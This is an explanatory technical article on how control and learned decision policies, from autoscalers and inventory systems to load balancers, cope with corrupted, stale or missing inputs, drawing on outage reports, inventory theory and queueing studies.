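# How learned decision policies behave when their input data are wrong, late or out of date

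## Policies, their inputs and the ways inputs go wrong

In control engineering and machine learning, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. An autoscaler reads the load on a web service and starts or stops servers. A replenishment system reads stock, price and expected demand and places an order. A robot controller turns camera images and joint angles into motor commands, and a language-model agent reads documents and the output of software tools and then buys, edits or replies. Some policies are a few lines written by hand. Others are learned, meaning an algorithm fitted the rule to past data or to the results of trial and error, often in a simulator.

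Nearly all learned decision policies act on upstream inputs, which are values that another system supplies and the policy neither produces nor verifies. If such a value is clearly invalid, the software usually stops or raises an alarm. A silent defect is a false value that has the right type and a plausible size, so it raises no alarm and the policy acts on it as it would on any other value.

### From the world to the action

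At time $t$ the world is in some true state $s_t$, such as the water level in a tank, today's price of a part, or the number of requests waiting at a server. An instrument measures this state, a chain of networks and databases carries the measurement, and the policy receives an observed value $o_t$. The policy $\pi$ chooses the action $a_t = \pi(o_t)$, which results in a cost $c(s_t, a_t)$. Because the action depends on the observed value but the cost depends on the true state, a mismatch between the two can lead the policy to choose a poor action.

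Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, splits the step from state to observation into parts. In the notation used here,

$$o_t = D_t\big(h(s_t) + b_t + n_t\big),$$

where $h$ is the measurement itself, $b_t$ the bias of the instrument, $n_t$ random noise, and $D_t$ whatever the data path does to the number on its way. On a healthy path $D_t$ leaves the number alone. A sensor that drifts has a growing $b_t$; a message queue that sends last minute's readings again has a faulty $D_t$.

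Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, writes a constant delay as $o_t = s_{t-\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the age of the observed value. The policy then picks $\pi(s_{t-\tau})$, which may be the best action for the old state but not for the current one. How much this matters depends on how fast the state changes. A day-old price is harmless if the supplier revises prices once a year, but a ten-second-old load reading may be useless during a traffic spike.

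### How defects differ

The simplest distinction is between corrupted, stale and missing inputs. A corrupted input was wrong from the start. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), a test of language-model agents that analyse data, creates such inputs by multiplying a requested total by some factor, reversing the sign of a growth rate, attaching a statistic to the wrong entity, or converting a unit. A stale input was once correct but is now out of date, like the 120-day-old price that *SARC-DQ* (Besanson, 2026), a study of agents that order stock, uses as its recurring example. When an input is missing, what happens next depends on how a programmer chose to handle the gap. In the simulated building controller of *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026), a missing carbon dioxide reading leaves the ventilation on its previous setting, so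 the controller is acting on old data. Software that fills the gap with a zero creates a corrupted input instead.

The categories of bad input overlap in other cases too. A sensor stuck at its last reading is broken, but it also delivers a stale input that keeps getting older, possibly under a fresh timestamp. *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), which injects faults into agents' stored memory, has a category for conflicting records alongside missing, stale and flipped ones. When two records contradict each other, at least one must be wrong or out of date, so conflict is better treated as a sign of a defect than as a separate kind of defect.

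Defects also differ in where the clues to them appear. Some are visible in the data itself, such as a negative stock level or an empty supplier field in an order record. Others show only in metadata, the data about a value such as its timestamp, version or source. For example, a price of 14.20 that was correct in June but is now out of date looks the same as a current price of 14.20. Besanson compared two automatic checkers, one that read only the values and one that also read metadata and applied fixed rules. On 100 episodes with a stale price, the first caught none and the second caught all.

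Besanson had labelled each type of defect in advance as visible in the value or only in the metadata, and some labels turned out wrong. Superseded master records were labelled as metadata defects, but the values-only checker caught every one because the current record was next to the old one and the two disagreed. Whether a defect is visible therefore depends on what other data the system reading it has access to and which checks it runs. Neither checker caught any silent changes of unit or plausible outliers. The outliers did leave a trace in the record of where the value came from, but neither checker had a rule that used it.

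Klymenko gives a short proof that some defects cannot be detected from the data a policy receives. Suppose the data path is working correctly and an instrument reports the level of a tank directly. The reading becomes $s_t + b_t + n_t + \delta$, with the same noise, whether the level rises by $\delta$ or the level stays the same and the instrument's bias rises by $\delta$. No test on that stream alone can tell the two cases apart better than chance, regardless of model size or the amount of data.

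Distinguishing a sensor fault from a real change in the process takes information from outside the sensor's own data stream. Physical limits are one source. The water level in Klymenko's simulated tank can move by at most 0.075 cm a second (calculated), so a jump of 5 cm within one second cannot be real, but a drift of 5 cm over four minutes could be. Of 207 sensor drifts detected from one stream, Klymenko's method classified 2 as sensor faults and 176 as real changes in the process. With a second sensor that measured the rate of change, it correctly classified 198 of 213 as sensor faults.

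The last distinction is how many decisions a defect affects. Random noise is nearly independent across decisions, so one pump runs a little too long and the next a little too short. A wrong price in a master table affects every order that uses it. If each of 10,000 orders is off by a typical amount $e$, independent errors partly cancel and total about $100e$, while a shared error totals $10{,}000e$. The difference matters most when the decisions share a resource, such as a warehouse, a budget or a road. When each decision's loss depends only on its own error, sharing the error leaves the expected total loss unchanged but makes the total vary much more. Successive decisions can also share an error. Saad Saoud models sensor noise as a fresh draw for each reading but drift as an accumulating random walk, so much of today's drift still affects the same controller's decisions tomorrow.

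### Silent defects, crashes and bad training data

Sensor engineers have long distinguished faults that stop a device from faults that do not. *Tureis* (2026), a work on smart-home devices, calls them fail-stop and non-fail-stop faults. After a fail-stop fault the sensor shuts down, which the surrounding software can detect and respond to by retrying, switching to a spare or calling a person. After a non-fail-stop fault the sensor keeps sending incorrect data. If a false reading is well-formed, the software has no such signal to respond to, and the reading keeps influencing actions until somebody checks it against actual conditions.

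Errors in training data damage $\pi$ itself, so the policy chooses badly even when every $o_t$ is correct, and cleaning the live feed does not help. A silent defect, by contrast, can make even a flawless policy choose badly. The two problems overlap when a policy keeps learning in service, because a false reading can then spoil both the current action and the rule that will choose the next one. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) re-evaluated three learned controllers, one of which, the container autoscaler of Rossi and colleagues, keeps learning in this way.

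### Two outages

On 18 November 2025, one defective file caused a crash and a silent failure at the same time. Cloudflare, whose proxy servers sit between many websites and their visitors, runs a machine-learning model that scores how likely each web request is to come from a bot. The model reads a feature file, which lists the traits it uses. A database query regenerates this file every few minutes, and Cloudflare then sends it to its whole network. According to the post-mortem by Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC, and the query began to return duplicate rows because it did not filter by database name. The file doubled in size. The software normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200, which the enlarged file exceeded.

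Cloudflare was then moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one. The new proxy crashed and returned error pages. The old proxy showed no errors but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers' rules for blocking bots would have turned away many legitimate visitors. The bot model's input was a corrupted file, shared by the entire network, and the fault was visible in its contents. The blocking rules' input was worse because it was a well-formed number that gave no sign of a fault.

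Cloudflare's chart of the outage counts server errors, so it does not show the zero scores. Yet this silent failure did less harm than the errors in some cases. Customers whose rules ignored the bot score saw no effect, and at 13:05 the engineers moved two internal services onto an older version of the proxy because the impact there was smaller. A false value harms a policy only to the extent that it changes the policy's action. The degree to which the action changes with the input is known as responsiveness.

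The other outage began with out-of-date data. DynamoDB is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database service that many other AWS services depend on. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, it became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. The automation involved maintains the DNS records that other computers use to find which addresses to contact. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a Planner keeps producing new plans for those records, and three independent Enactors apply them. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

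That night one Enactor passed the check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them to all the endpoints. The slow Enactor then wrote its old plan over the new one. Its check had been correct when it ran but, in AWS's words, "was stale by this time". The second Enactor's clean-up routine deleted the old plan as obsolete, which removed every address for the service's regional endpoint and left the system in a state that only human operators could repair. DynamoDB recovered in under three hours, but trouble in dependent services lasted into the next afternoon.

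This system was automated but used no learned model, so better training would not have helped. Both the old plan and the clean-up routine were needed to empty the record. The failure is still relevant to learned policies because the result of a freshness check is itself an observed value, which starts to age as soon as the check finishes.

In the same outage, a silent error got past a safeguard. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass an account-data system whenever that system failed to respond properly. During the outage the system responded with invalid answers, which did not trigger the bypass, and the Support Center blocked legitimate customers from opening support cases.

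### Three measures of the damage

Three quantities easily pass for one another when people discuss how well a policy copes with bad inputs. Let $C^*$ be the cost of the best possible decisions, $C_{\text{clean}}$ the policy's cost with correct inputs, and $C_{\text{def}}$ its cost in the same episodes with defective ones. Degradation is $C_{\text{def}} - C_{\text{clean}}$, the harm that the defect adds. Absolute loss is $C_{\text{def}} - C^*$, the whole distance from the best possible result, including whatever the policy was already doing badly. Detection is the share of defective inputs that the policy, or a monitor beside it, flags. An invented example shows how far they can diverge:

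| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible cost | 100 | 100 |
| Cost with correct inputs | 104 | 140 |
| Cost with defective inputs | 124 | 145 |
| Degradation | 20 | 5 |
| Absolute loss | 24 | 45 |
| Defects flagged | 0% | 30% |

Bad inputs degrade policy A four times as much as policy B, but A is still better by 21 units. When the inputs are good, A is better by 36 units. B's flags help only if a person or a program acts on them.

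Late readings can also reverse the ranking of two controllers. Khilji and colleagues compared the learned Rossi autoscaler with a controller built to the specification of the standard autoscaler in Kubernetes, the most widely deployed system for running containers. The standard controller's cost was 31.6 units lower than the learned one's with current readings, but 23.0 units higher with readings ten seconds old. The better choice therefore depends on how often readings lag. Calculated from these two figures, the standard controller has the lower overall cost unless lag of that size affects more than about 58% of operation. With a higher target for server utilisation, the standard controller had the lower cost under lag as well.

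To measure degradation properly, an experimenter runs each episode twice with the same random draws, once with the defect and once without it as the clean counterfactual. Individual results can still mislead. For example, an agent that orders too much because of a stale price comes out ahead if demand happens to be high that day. Besanson therefore keeps these negative losses in the average instead of setting them to zero.

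The number of changed decisions does not measure how much harm bad inputs cause. In 2.59% of steps in Saad Saoud's simulated building, a controller using ordinary sensor readings made a different decision from the same rule using the true carbon dioxide level. This rose to 7.00% when the sensors drifted at eight times the normal rate, yet air quality, energy use and comfort barely differed. But bad readings could do little harm in this building, because the air exceeded the limit 48.2% of the time with no control at all and 41.3% of the time with perfect information. The reference rule also uses the same threshold, only with better data, so the comparison measures the effect of worse data but not how far both controllers fall short of the best possible one.

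A detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that flags everything catches every defect. On simulated signals, Klymenko's detectors caught 96.3% of injected events, which included real process changes as well as faults, with 0.22 false alarms an hour. When Klymenko injected the same events into recordings from industrial equipment, the detectors caught 80.8%, with 3.6 false alarms an hour.

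## Estimating what a wrong input will cost

When a monitor catches only some defects, the builder of a policy still has to estimate how much the missed ones will cost. Researchers in inventory theory have studied this question for decades. Their simplest models are small enough to calculate the cost of an input error by hand, and several large retailers now train policies on more complex versions of the same problems.

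### Why small errors are cheap

The economic order quantity, which Ford Harris published in 1913, is the oldest of these models. A shop sells $D$ units a year at a steady rate. Each order costs $K$ to place, whatever its size, and each unit costs $h$ a year to hold. If the shop orders $Q$ units at a time, it places $D/Q$ orders a year and holds $Q/2$ units on average, so its yearly cost is

$$C(Q) = \frac{KD}{Q} + \frac{hQ}{2}.$$

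The cost is lowest at $Q^* = \sqrt{2KD/h}$. There the two terms are equal, and together they come to $C^* = \sqrt{2KDh}$.

Now suppose the shop's demand figure is wrong by a factor $r$, so that it calculates with $rD$ and orders $\sqrt{r}\,Q^*$. True demand is still $D$. The ordering cost therefore falls by a factor of $\sqrt{r}$ and the holding cost rises by the same factor. Each made up half of $C^*$, which gives

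$$\frac{C}{C^*} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{r} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}\right).$$

An invented example has true demand of 3,600 units a year, €50 per order and €4 a year to hold a unit:

| Yearly demand in the system | Order size | Yearly cost | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,600 (correct) | 300 | €1,200 | none |
| 5,400 ($r = 1.5$) | 367 | €1,225 | 2% |
| 7,200 ($r = 2$) | 424 | €1,273 | 6% |
| 43,200 ($r = 12$) | 1,039 | €2,252 | 88% |

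The last row corresponds to confusing units with dozens. The error costs the same in either direction, because the formula gives the same result for $r$ and $1/r$. If a system reads 300 dozen as 300 units, it orders 87 at a time, which also costs €2,252.

Small errors raise cost very little because the cost curve is flat around its lowest point. For a small relative error $\delta$, cost rises by a fraction of about $\delta^2/8$, so random errors with a typical size of 20% add about 0.5%. A unit error that makes the input wrong by a factor of 12 adds about 175 times as much. A team that adds 20% noise to its demand feed and sees costs barely move may therefore wrongly conclude that its policy tolerates bad data in general.

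The square root also reduces the effect of an error, but only if the error enters before the square root is taken. If the shop calculates correctly but the supplier's software reads an order for 300 units as 300 dozen, the order is 12 times too large. The cost is then $\frac{1}{2}(12 + \frac{1}{12})$, or about six, times the minimum.

The formula covers only the size of each order, but shops usually use the same demand figure to decide when to order. Suppose the shop in the example sells 10 units a day and waits five days for a delivery. It should reorder when 50 units are left. If its system records half the true demand, it reorders at 25, has an empty shelf for the second half of each five-day wait, and loses 25 sales each time, more than a tenth of its total. By the order-quantity formula, the same error would raise costs by only 6%.

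A similar estimate works for other policies. If a policy is close to optimal and its costs vary smoothly, an input error of size $e$ adds roughly

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\beta^2 e^2$$

to the cost of a decision. Here $\beta$ is the policy's responsiveness, in units of action per unit of input, and $\kappa$ measures how sharply costs curve upward around the best action. Halving the responsiveness cuts the cost of an input error to a quarter, though it also makes the policy slower to follow real changes. If the policy was already ordering too much, the estimate needs another term, because an error that pushes orders down will then save money.

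The estimate is unreliable for large errors, such as the unit mistake. It is also unreliable when an error changes the data that later decisions will use, which is how a wrong stock record can keep a shelf empty for months.

### What a noisy signal is worth

The main result about inputs that are always noisy is a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953, in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*. If two signals are about the same state of the world, and the second could be produced by adding random noise to the first, then every decision-maker, however they weigh different mistakes, can do at least as well with the first signal as with the second. Blackwell also proved the converse: if every decision-maker can do at least as well with the first signal, the second must be equivalent to a noisier copy of it.

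Noise lowers the value of a signal, but never below zero, because someone who knows that a signal is pure noise can ignore it and be no worse off than without it. A bad signal does harm when someone treats it as a good one.

In an invented example, one in ten of a shop's shelves is empty. Sending an employee to check a shelf, and refill it if necessary, costs €2, while leaving an empty shelf alone costs €10 in lost sales. The shop can install a sensor that reports each shelf as full or empty.

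| Sensor | What the shop does | Average cost per shelf |
|---|---|---|
| None | Checks nothing | €1.00 |
| Right 90% of the time | Checks shelves reported empty | €0.46 |
| Right 60% of the time, and the shop knows it | Ignores the sensor | €1.00 |
| Right 60% of the time, but the shop believes 90% | Checks shelves reported empty | €1.24 |

When the poor sensor reports an empty shelf, the chance that the shelf is empty is only 14%. A check is worth its cost only when that chance is above 20%, so the shop should not send anyone to look. A shop that trusts the sensor sends someone anyway and ends up worse off than if it had no sensor.

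If the good sensor turns into the poor one without warning, the cost rises by €0.78. Of this, €0.54 comes from losing information and €0.24 from trusting the sensor as if it were still good. A warning that the sensor has become unreliable saves only the €0.24. To recover the rest, the shop needs a repaired sensor or another source of information.

Blackwell's theorem assumes that the decision-maker knows how the signal relates to the truth and responds optimally. A learned policy can meet that condition only if its training data reflected how noisy the signal is, because training on perfect readings gives it no incentive to learn when to rely on them less.

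### Errors that block their own correction

Many replenishment systems use an order-up-to rule, known in inventory theory as a base-stock policy. At each review, the system orders enough to bring the total of stock on hand and stock on its way up to a target. Say the target is 100 and the true total is 60. If the system misreads the total as 80, it orders 20 units instead of 40. At the next review, it reads the correct total and adds the missing 20 units to its usual order. The mistake leaves the shop 20 units short for one review period.

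A lasting error in the stock record can stop a system from reordering. Suppose the record shows 20 units of a product, the shelf holds none, and the system reorders when the record falls to 10. Customers find nothing to buy, so the tills register no sales and the record stays at 20. The system never reorders, and the shelf stays empty until somebody counts the stock. Retailers call the missing units phantom stock, and researchers call the stuck record freezing or stock freezing.

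Phantom stock can also distort a second input, the demand forecast. If the shop bases its forecast on sales, the forecast falls towards zero while the shelf is empty. Counting the stock then corrects the record but leaves the forecast too low, so the next orders will be too small.

An error in the other direction is easier to find. If the record shows 0 and the shelf holds 20, the shop orders too early and pays to hold the extra stock, but the product keeps selling and each sale contradicts the record. With phantom stock, the empty shelf stops sales, so they can't reveal the error.

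*Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) found that 65% of nearly 370,000 inventory records from 37 stores of one retailer were inaccurate. A record that is off by one unit counts as inaccurate, so this percentage does not measure how much the errors cost. Differences between product categories accounted for 26.4% of the variation in the errors, and differences between stores for only 2.7%. Most of the variation was therefore among individual products, so a single correction for each store would not remove it.

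In *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, Kang and Gershwin (2005) used analysis and simulation to show that a low rate of undetected stock loss can cause severe stockouts, and that the lost sales can far exceed the value of the missing goods.

For example, suppose the shop that sells 10 units a day now keeps 10 units of safety stock and reorders when its record falls to 60. For every 100 units sold, one disappears without being recorded. After about 1,000 sales, or 100 days, the missing units equal the safety stock, and the shelf starts to run empty before each delivery. It stays empty for longer each time, until it is empty for the full five days the shop waits for a delivery. After about 6,000 sales, 60 units are missing. The shelf now empties before the record falls to 60, so the shop stops ordering. It has lost 60 units to theft or damage, but it loses every later sale until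 someone counts the stock.

Order size can affect how accurate the records are. Rekik, Rogelio and colleagues (2026), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, studied 24,000 products in 11 stores. In a 2025 preprint of the study, they argue that each delivery gives staff another chance to make a mistake when checking the quantities, moving the goods and updating the record. High stock levels also make the goods harder to track. Frequent small orders and rare large ones therefore both carry a risk that the order-quantity formula leaves out, and the preprint recommends accounting for it when setting order quantities.

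### Keeping a probability instead of a count

*Retail Inventory Management When Records Are Inaccurate* (DeHoratius, Mersereau and Schrage, 2008) replaces the single number in the stock record with a probability for each possible number of units on the shelf. The system updates these probabilities after each period's sales and deliveries. A sale shows that the shelf was not empty, while a period without sales raises the estimated probability that it is.

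Suppose a product sells an average of two units a day, and sales follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. On a day when it is in stock, the chance of no sales is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. If the system starts with a 2% probability that the shelf is empty, that probability rises to 13% after one day without sales, 53% after two days and 89% after three. A system that uses these probabilities will soon place an order or send someone to look, even though the old record would still show 20 units.

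For a slower product that sells one unit every ten days, the probability of an empty shelf takes much longer to pass 50%, 39 days. The expected number of lost sales by that point is just under four for both products, because the evidence builds up in proportion to the sales that should have happened.

In simulations by DeHoratius, Mersereau and Schrage, ordering rules that used the probabilities avoided freezing and recovered much of the cost of inaccurate records. Their method of choosing which products to count also did better than the zero balance walk, a common retail practice in which staff check the store for empty shelves. Freezing occurs in real data as well. *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Model for Inventory Level Estimation in Retail Marketing* (2016) presents a model prompted by apparent cases of freezing at TIA, an Ecuadorian grocer.

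The calculation depends on knowing how fast the product should sell. Several days without sales could mean that the shelf is empty or that customers have lost interest. Sales of one product in one store may not be enough to tell which, just as a single sensor in Klymenko's tank could not distinguish drift from a real change in level.

Other stores can supply the missing comparison. *Near-Optimal Entrywise Anomaly Detection for Low-Rank Matrices with Sub-Exponential Noise* (Farias, Li and Peng, 2020) arranges sales in a table with a row for each store and a column for each product. It assumes that a few underlying patterns explain most of the table, so sales elsewhere give a good estimate of what each product should sell in each store. The algorithm first smooths the table, then estimates how common anomalies are and how much they reduce sales. From this it calculates the probability that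 each entry is an anomaly, and it flags entries while keeping false alarms within a limit set by the user.

This method scored 19% higher than earlier optimisation methods on data from a large retailer and 13% higher on synthetic data. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a detector ranks true anomalies above normal entries. Farias and colleagues also say that phantom stock costs the retail industry up to 4% of annual revenue, but they give this figure as motivation and do not measure it.

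### How forecasts amplify an error

Forecasts also introduce persistent errors, because they carry each observation into later decisions. In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) calculated how much forecasting can magnify changes in demand. The bullwhip effect is the tendency of orders to vary more than sales.

In their model, a shop forecasts demand by averaging the last $p$ periods, and deliveries take $L$ periods. Leaving safety stock aside, the shop's target is $L$ times the average. Each period it replaces what it has just sold and adjusts for any change in the target. The average moves by the difference between the newest demand figure and the one that drops out, divided by $p$. The order is therefore

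$$q_t = \left(1 + \frac{L}{p}\right)d_{t-1} - \frac{L}{p}\,d_{t-p-1},$$

where $d_{t-1}$ is the latest demand and $d_{t-p-1}$ is the figure leaving the average. If demand in each period is independent of demand in the others, the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand is

$$\left(1+\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{L}{p}\right)^2 = 1 + \frac{2L}{p} + \frac{2L^2}{p^2}.$$

Chen and colleagues proved that this is a lower bound, since safety stock calculated from the same recent data can only add to the variation in orders. With a delivery time of 5 periods and an average over 10 periods, orders vary at least 2.5 times as much as demand. Averaging over 20 periods reduces the bound to 1.625.

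The same equation gives the effect of a single false entry. Suppose a scanning error registers 100 sales that never took place, with $L = 5$ and $p = 10$. The system subtracts 100 units from the stock record and raises its forecast, so it orders 150 units too many. Ten periods later the false figure drops out of the average, and the system orders 50 too few. The forecast is then correct again, but the shop holds 100 more units than the stock record shows until someone counts the stock.

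A longer average makes the forecast's part of this error smaller but longer-lasting. With a 20-period average, the false entry inflates the target by 25 units instead of 50, but for twice as long. If each unit costs a fixed amount per period to hold, the total cost is the same. The longer average is better when large swings are disproportionately expensive, for example because they overfill a warehouse, but it responds more slowly to a real change in demand.

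The swings grow further if suppliers see only the orders they receive. In a chain of three firms that all use $L = 5$ and $p = 10$ and treat incoming orders as demand, the bound for the variance of the last firm's orders is $2.5^3$, or about 15.6, times the variance of customer demand. If every firm can see what customers buy, the bound falls to 8.5 times. Each order in such a chain can be an accurate, up-to-date record of what the buyer requested, and it misleads the supplier only because the supplier uses it to measure customer demand.

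### Learned replenishment policies and wrong records

We can calculate how the classical rules respond to errors, but we have to test learned policies to find out how they respond. There appears to be no published experiment that gives a learned replenishment policy deliberately wrong stock records. Besanson's ordering agents were language models, which differ from the neural networks that retailers train by reinforcement learning, where an algorithm improves a policy by trial and error.

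With correct data, the best of these networks come close to the lowest possible cost. Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023), in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*, trained policies on four kinds of problem for which researchers can calculate or bound that cost. On average the policies came within 0.35% of it in every case. Earlier general-purpose training methods were less dependable. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they matched strong hand-written rules on some classic problems only after extensive tuning, and specialised policies often did better.

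How researchers train these policies helps explain why nobody has measured the effect of wrong records. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, built a simulator for Amazon from historical data. It calculates each period's stock from the previous stock, deliveries and demand, with no separate record that could differ from the actual stock. Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics*, made deliveries less reliable, so that an order for 100 units might bring only 75, perhaps in several shipments. But their simulator also starts from a known stock level and adds exactly what arrives, so the policy learns to cope with uncertain supply while always having accurate stock information.

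A simulator could represent wrong records by storing two numbers for each product, the true stock and the recorded stock. The policy would receive the recorded number, while sales and costs would depend on the true one.

Wrong records would matter most in a system that already places orders on a large scale. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, describe a learned policy that by October 2025 controlled replenishment for every product that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall platform, covering more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. The policy calculates an order as

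$$q_t = \max\{\,w(I_t, x_t)\cdot f(x_t) - T(I_t),\; 0\,\}.$$

Here $I_t$ describes stock on hand and on its way, $T$ is the total of that stock, and $x_t$ holds other information about the product. The vector $f$ contains recent and longer-term demand, short- and long-term forecasts, and a constant. A neural network computes the weights $w$, so the first term is a learned stock target.

This structure makes some consequences predictable, although Xie and colleagues did not test them. They expect the target to depend mainly on the product information and only a little on current stock. If so, 20 phantom units will reduce an order by about 20, as they would under an order-up-to rule. A unit error that multiplied all four demand figures by 12 would raise the target about twelvefold if the weights stayed the same. The same error would raise the economic order quantity by less, because that quantity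 depends on the square root of demand.

Results from the live system give only indirect evidence. In a 2024 pilot on 10% of imported products, the policy cut stockouts by 0.83% and the average time goods stayed in stock by 9.53 days. Alibaba chose products with a lot of room for improvement, which limits how far the result applies to other products. After the wider launch in April 2025, stock turned over one day faster for imported products and two days faster for domestic ones, with no clear change in stockouts. Alibaba obtained these later figures by simulating its old policy under that month's conditions.

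The live policy presumably ran on records with whatever errors Alibaba's records normally have, so the results suggest that these errors did not cancel out its advantage. They do not show how much the errors reduced the policy's performance, because Alibaba did not run the same policy with corrected records. The stockout measure could also miss phantom stock. It counts the days on which demand used up the stock on hand, and if that stock figure comes from the same faulty records, it would leave out days when the shelf was empty but the records still showed stock.

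Inventory errors can also enter the training data. Alibaba aims to retrain the policy every six weeks or so, and it estimates the missing demand for days when a product ran out. If the record shows stock that does not exist, the day does not look like a stockout, so the zero sales enter the training data as zero demand. Online shops are somewhat better protected from this error than supermarkets, because customers order what the website lists as available and a warehouse worker soon finds an order that cannot be filled. The worker's report can then correct the record, though the customer has still lost the purchase.

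The closest available evidence on unfamiliar readings is in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), which examines how learned policies behave at stock levels they rarely meet. As stock rises, the best policy orders the same amount or less, and it cuts the order by at most one unit for each extra unit in stock. The learned policies mostly followed this pattern at familiar stock levels, but at unfamiliar levels some ordered more as stock rose. This fault barely affected their scores because the policies almost never reached those levels in the simulations. When deliveries took seven periods, the learned policies still earned 5.68% more than a standard order-up-to rule.

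Maggiar and colleagues then tested policies on sales data from Corporación Favorita, another Ecuadorian grocer. They trained 200 policies for each size of training set, using 26 weeks of data from 2013 that did not include Christmas. They tested on 30,000 products over about three years from January 2014, which included an earthquake in April 2016. After demand surged following the earthquake, one policy trained on 1,000 products began to buy more and more as its stock grew. For one product, stock usually ranged from about 0 to 300 units, and above that range the policy's orders were essentially noise.

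To prevent this, Maggiar and colleagues added a penalty during training whenever an order rose as stock rose, or fell by more than one unit for each extra unit of stock. In the earlier simulations, the penalty reduced the reward by at most 0.26%. On the grocery data with 1,000 training products, the 200 policies trained without the penalty had an average reward of about −735,000 per period, because some failed catastrophically. The median policy with the penalty earned about 2,200. With 10,000 training products, the average without the penalty was 2,232, so more data also removed most of the problem. The published tables repeat one row of figures under two different headings, so the averages with and without the penalty can't be compared reliably.

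The shocks in this experiment were real changes in demand, and the policies always received their true stock levels. A wrong stock record could also give a policy inputs unlike those it was trained on. If a unit error turned 300 units into 3,600, an order-up-to rule would order nothing, but a network that had not been trained on such large numbers might order a great deal. The penalty should make this less likely, but it does not rule it out, because training applies it only at the stock levels the policy reaches.

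Phantom stock of 20 units is a different case, because 20 is a familiar reading and the network will usually respond to it sensibly. The penalty cannot help there, because it trains the network to treat stock as a classical rule does, and a classical rule based on the recorded stock leaves the shelf empty.

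## Estimating what an old signal will cost when many decisions share it

An old reading can do more harm when many decisions rely on it, because those decisions change what the reading describes. Suppose a website shows that one of two hospitals has a short queue. The first few patients who go there save time, but if everyone who sees the page in the next half hour also goes there, that hospital's queue becomes the longer one. This happens even though the reading was correct when it appeared and each patient used it sensibly.

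Researchers have mostly studied this problem in load balancing, where a dispatcher assigns each arriving job to one of several servers. When the dispatcher knows the current queue lengths, sending every job to the shortest queue is often the best policy. Winston showed in 1977 that this minimises the average wait when the servers are identical and service times are exponentially distributed. But the rule depends on up-to-date queue lengths, and Lipshutz (2019) posed the case of old queue lengths as an open problem in *Open Problem—Load Balancing Using Delayed Information*.

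### How a short queue attracts too many jobs

Mitzenmacher, in *How Useful is Old Information?*, modelled $n$ identical servers. Jobs arrive at random times and take one unit of time each on average, and every server handles its jobs in order of arrival. Every $T$ units, the servers post their queue lengths on a shared board, which then stays the same until the next update. Mitzenmacher compared three main rules for choosing a server:

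- send the job to the server with the shortest posted queue;
- pick two servers at random and send the job to the one with the shorter posted queue;
- pick one server at random and ignore the board.

As an example, take 100 servers at 90% load, with an update every 10 units. About 900 jobs arrive between updates, and one server can finish about 10 in that time. If a single server has the shortest posted queue, the rules treat it very differently:

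| Rule | Jobs sent to that server | Jobs it can finish |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest posted queue | 900 | 10 |
| Shorter of two random queues | 18 | 10 |
| Random | 9 | 10 |

The figure is 18 because the server has a 2% chance of being in any random pair and gets the job whenever it is. Under the shortest-queue rule, the server ends the period with about 890 jobs waiting, while the other 99 servers receive no jobs.

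In practice, several servers usually tie for the shortest queue. At 90% load, a tenth of the servers are idle on average, so the board might show ten empty queues. The shortest-queue rule then sends each of these servers 90 jobs over the period, still nine times what it can finish. Since 90 jobs arrive per unit of time, the first ten occupy all ten servers after only 0.11 units. For the rest of the period, the rule sends jobs to servers that are no longer idle.

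Mitzenmacher calls this herd behaviour. The developers of TranSend, a network service that ran on a cluster of computers, encountered it in practice. They saw "rapid oscillations in queue lengths" because their system updated its load information periodically.

### Which rule wins as reports age

In Mitzenmacher's simulations, the shortest-queue rule was best with current reports, but even a very short update interval made it worse than random choice, especially under heavy load. Choosing between two random servers worked best over a wide range of intervals, and random choice worked best when the intervals were very long.

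*Interpreting Stale Load Information* (Dahlin, 1998) reports that, for one of these workloads with 100 servers, the shortest-queue rule beat the two-server rule by more than 70% when $T$ was below 0.1. The two-server rule beat random choice up to $T = 36$, but at $T = 100$ random choice was twice as good.

The two-server rule stays useful longer as reports age because it limits how many jobs go to one server. No server receives more than twice its normal share, so the favoured server's queue in the example grows by about 8 jobs per period instead of 890. Choosing among three servers would send it 27 jobs per period, which helps explain why Mitzenmacher found that two choices beat three over a wide range of intervals. The excess still builds up if the interval is long enough. With $T = 100$, the favoured server would receive 180 jobs and finish 100.

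Mitzenmacher also simulated a board that is always exactly $T$ units behind. At 90% load, jobs under the two-server rule spent an average of 3.2 units in the system when the reports were 1 unit old, 4.9 when they were 5 units old and 6.7 when they were 10 units old. Random choice gives a calculated average of 10 units regardless of the reports' age. Even reports ten times as old as the length of an average job therefore reduced the time jobs spent in the system, provided the dispatcher did not rely on them too heavily.

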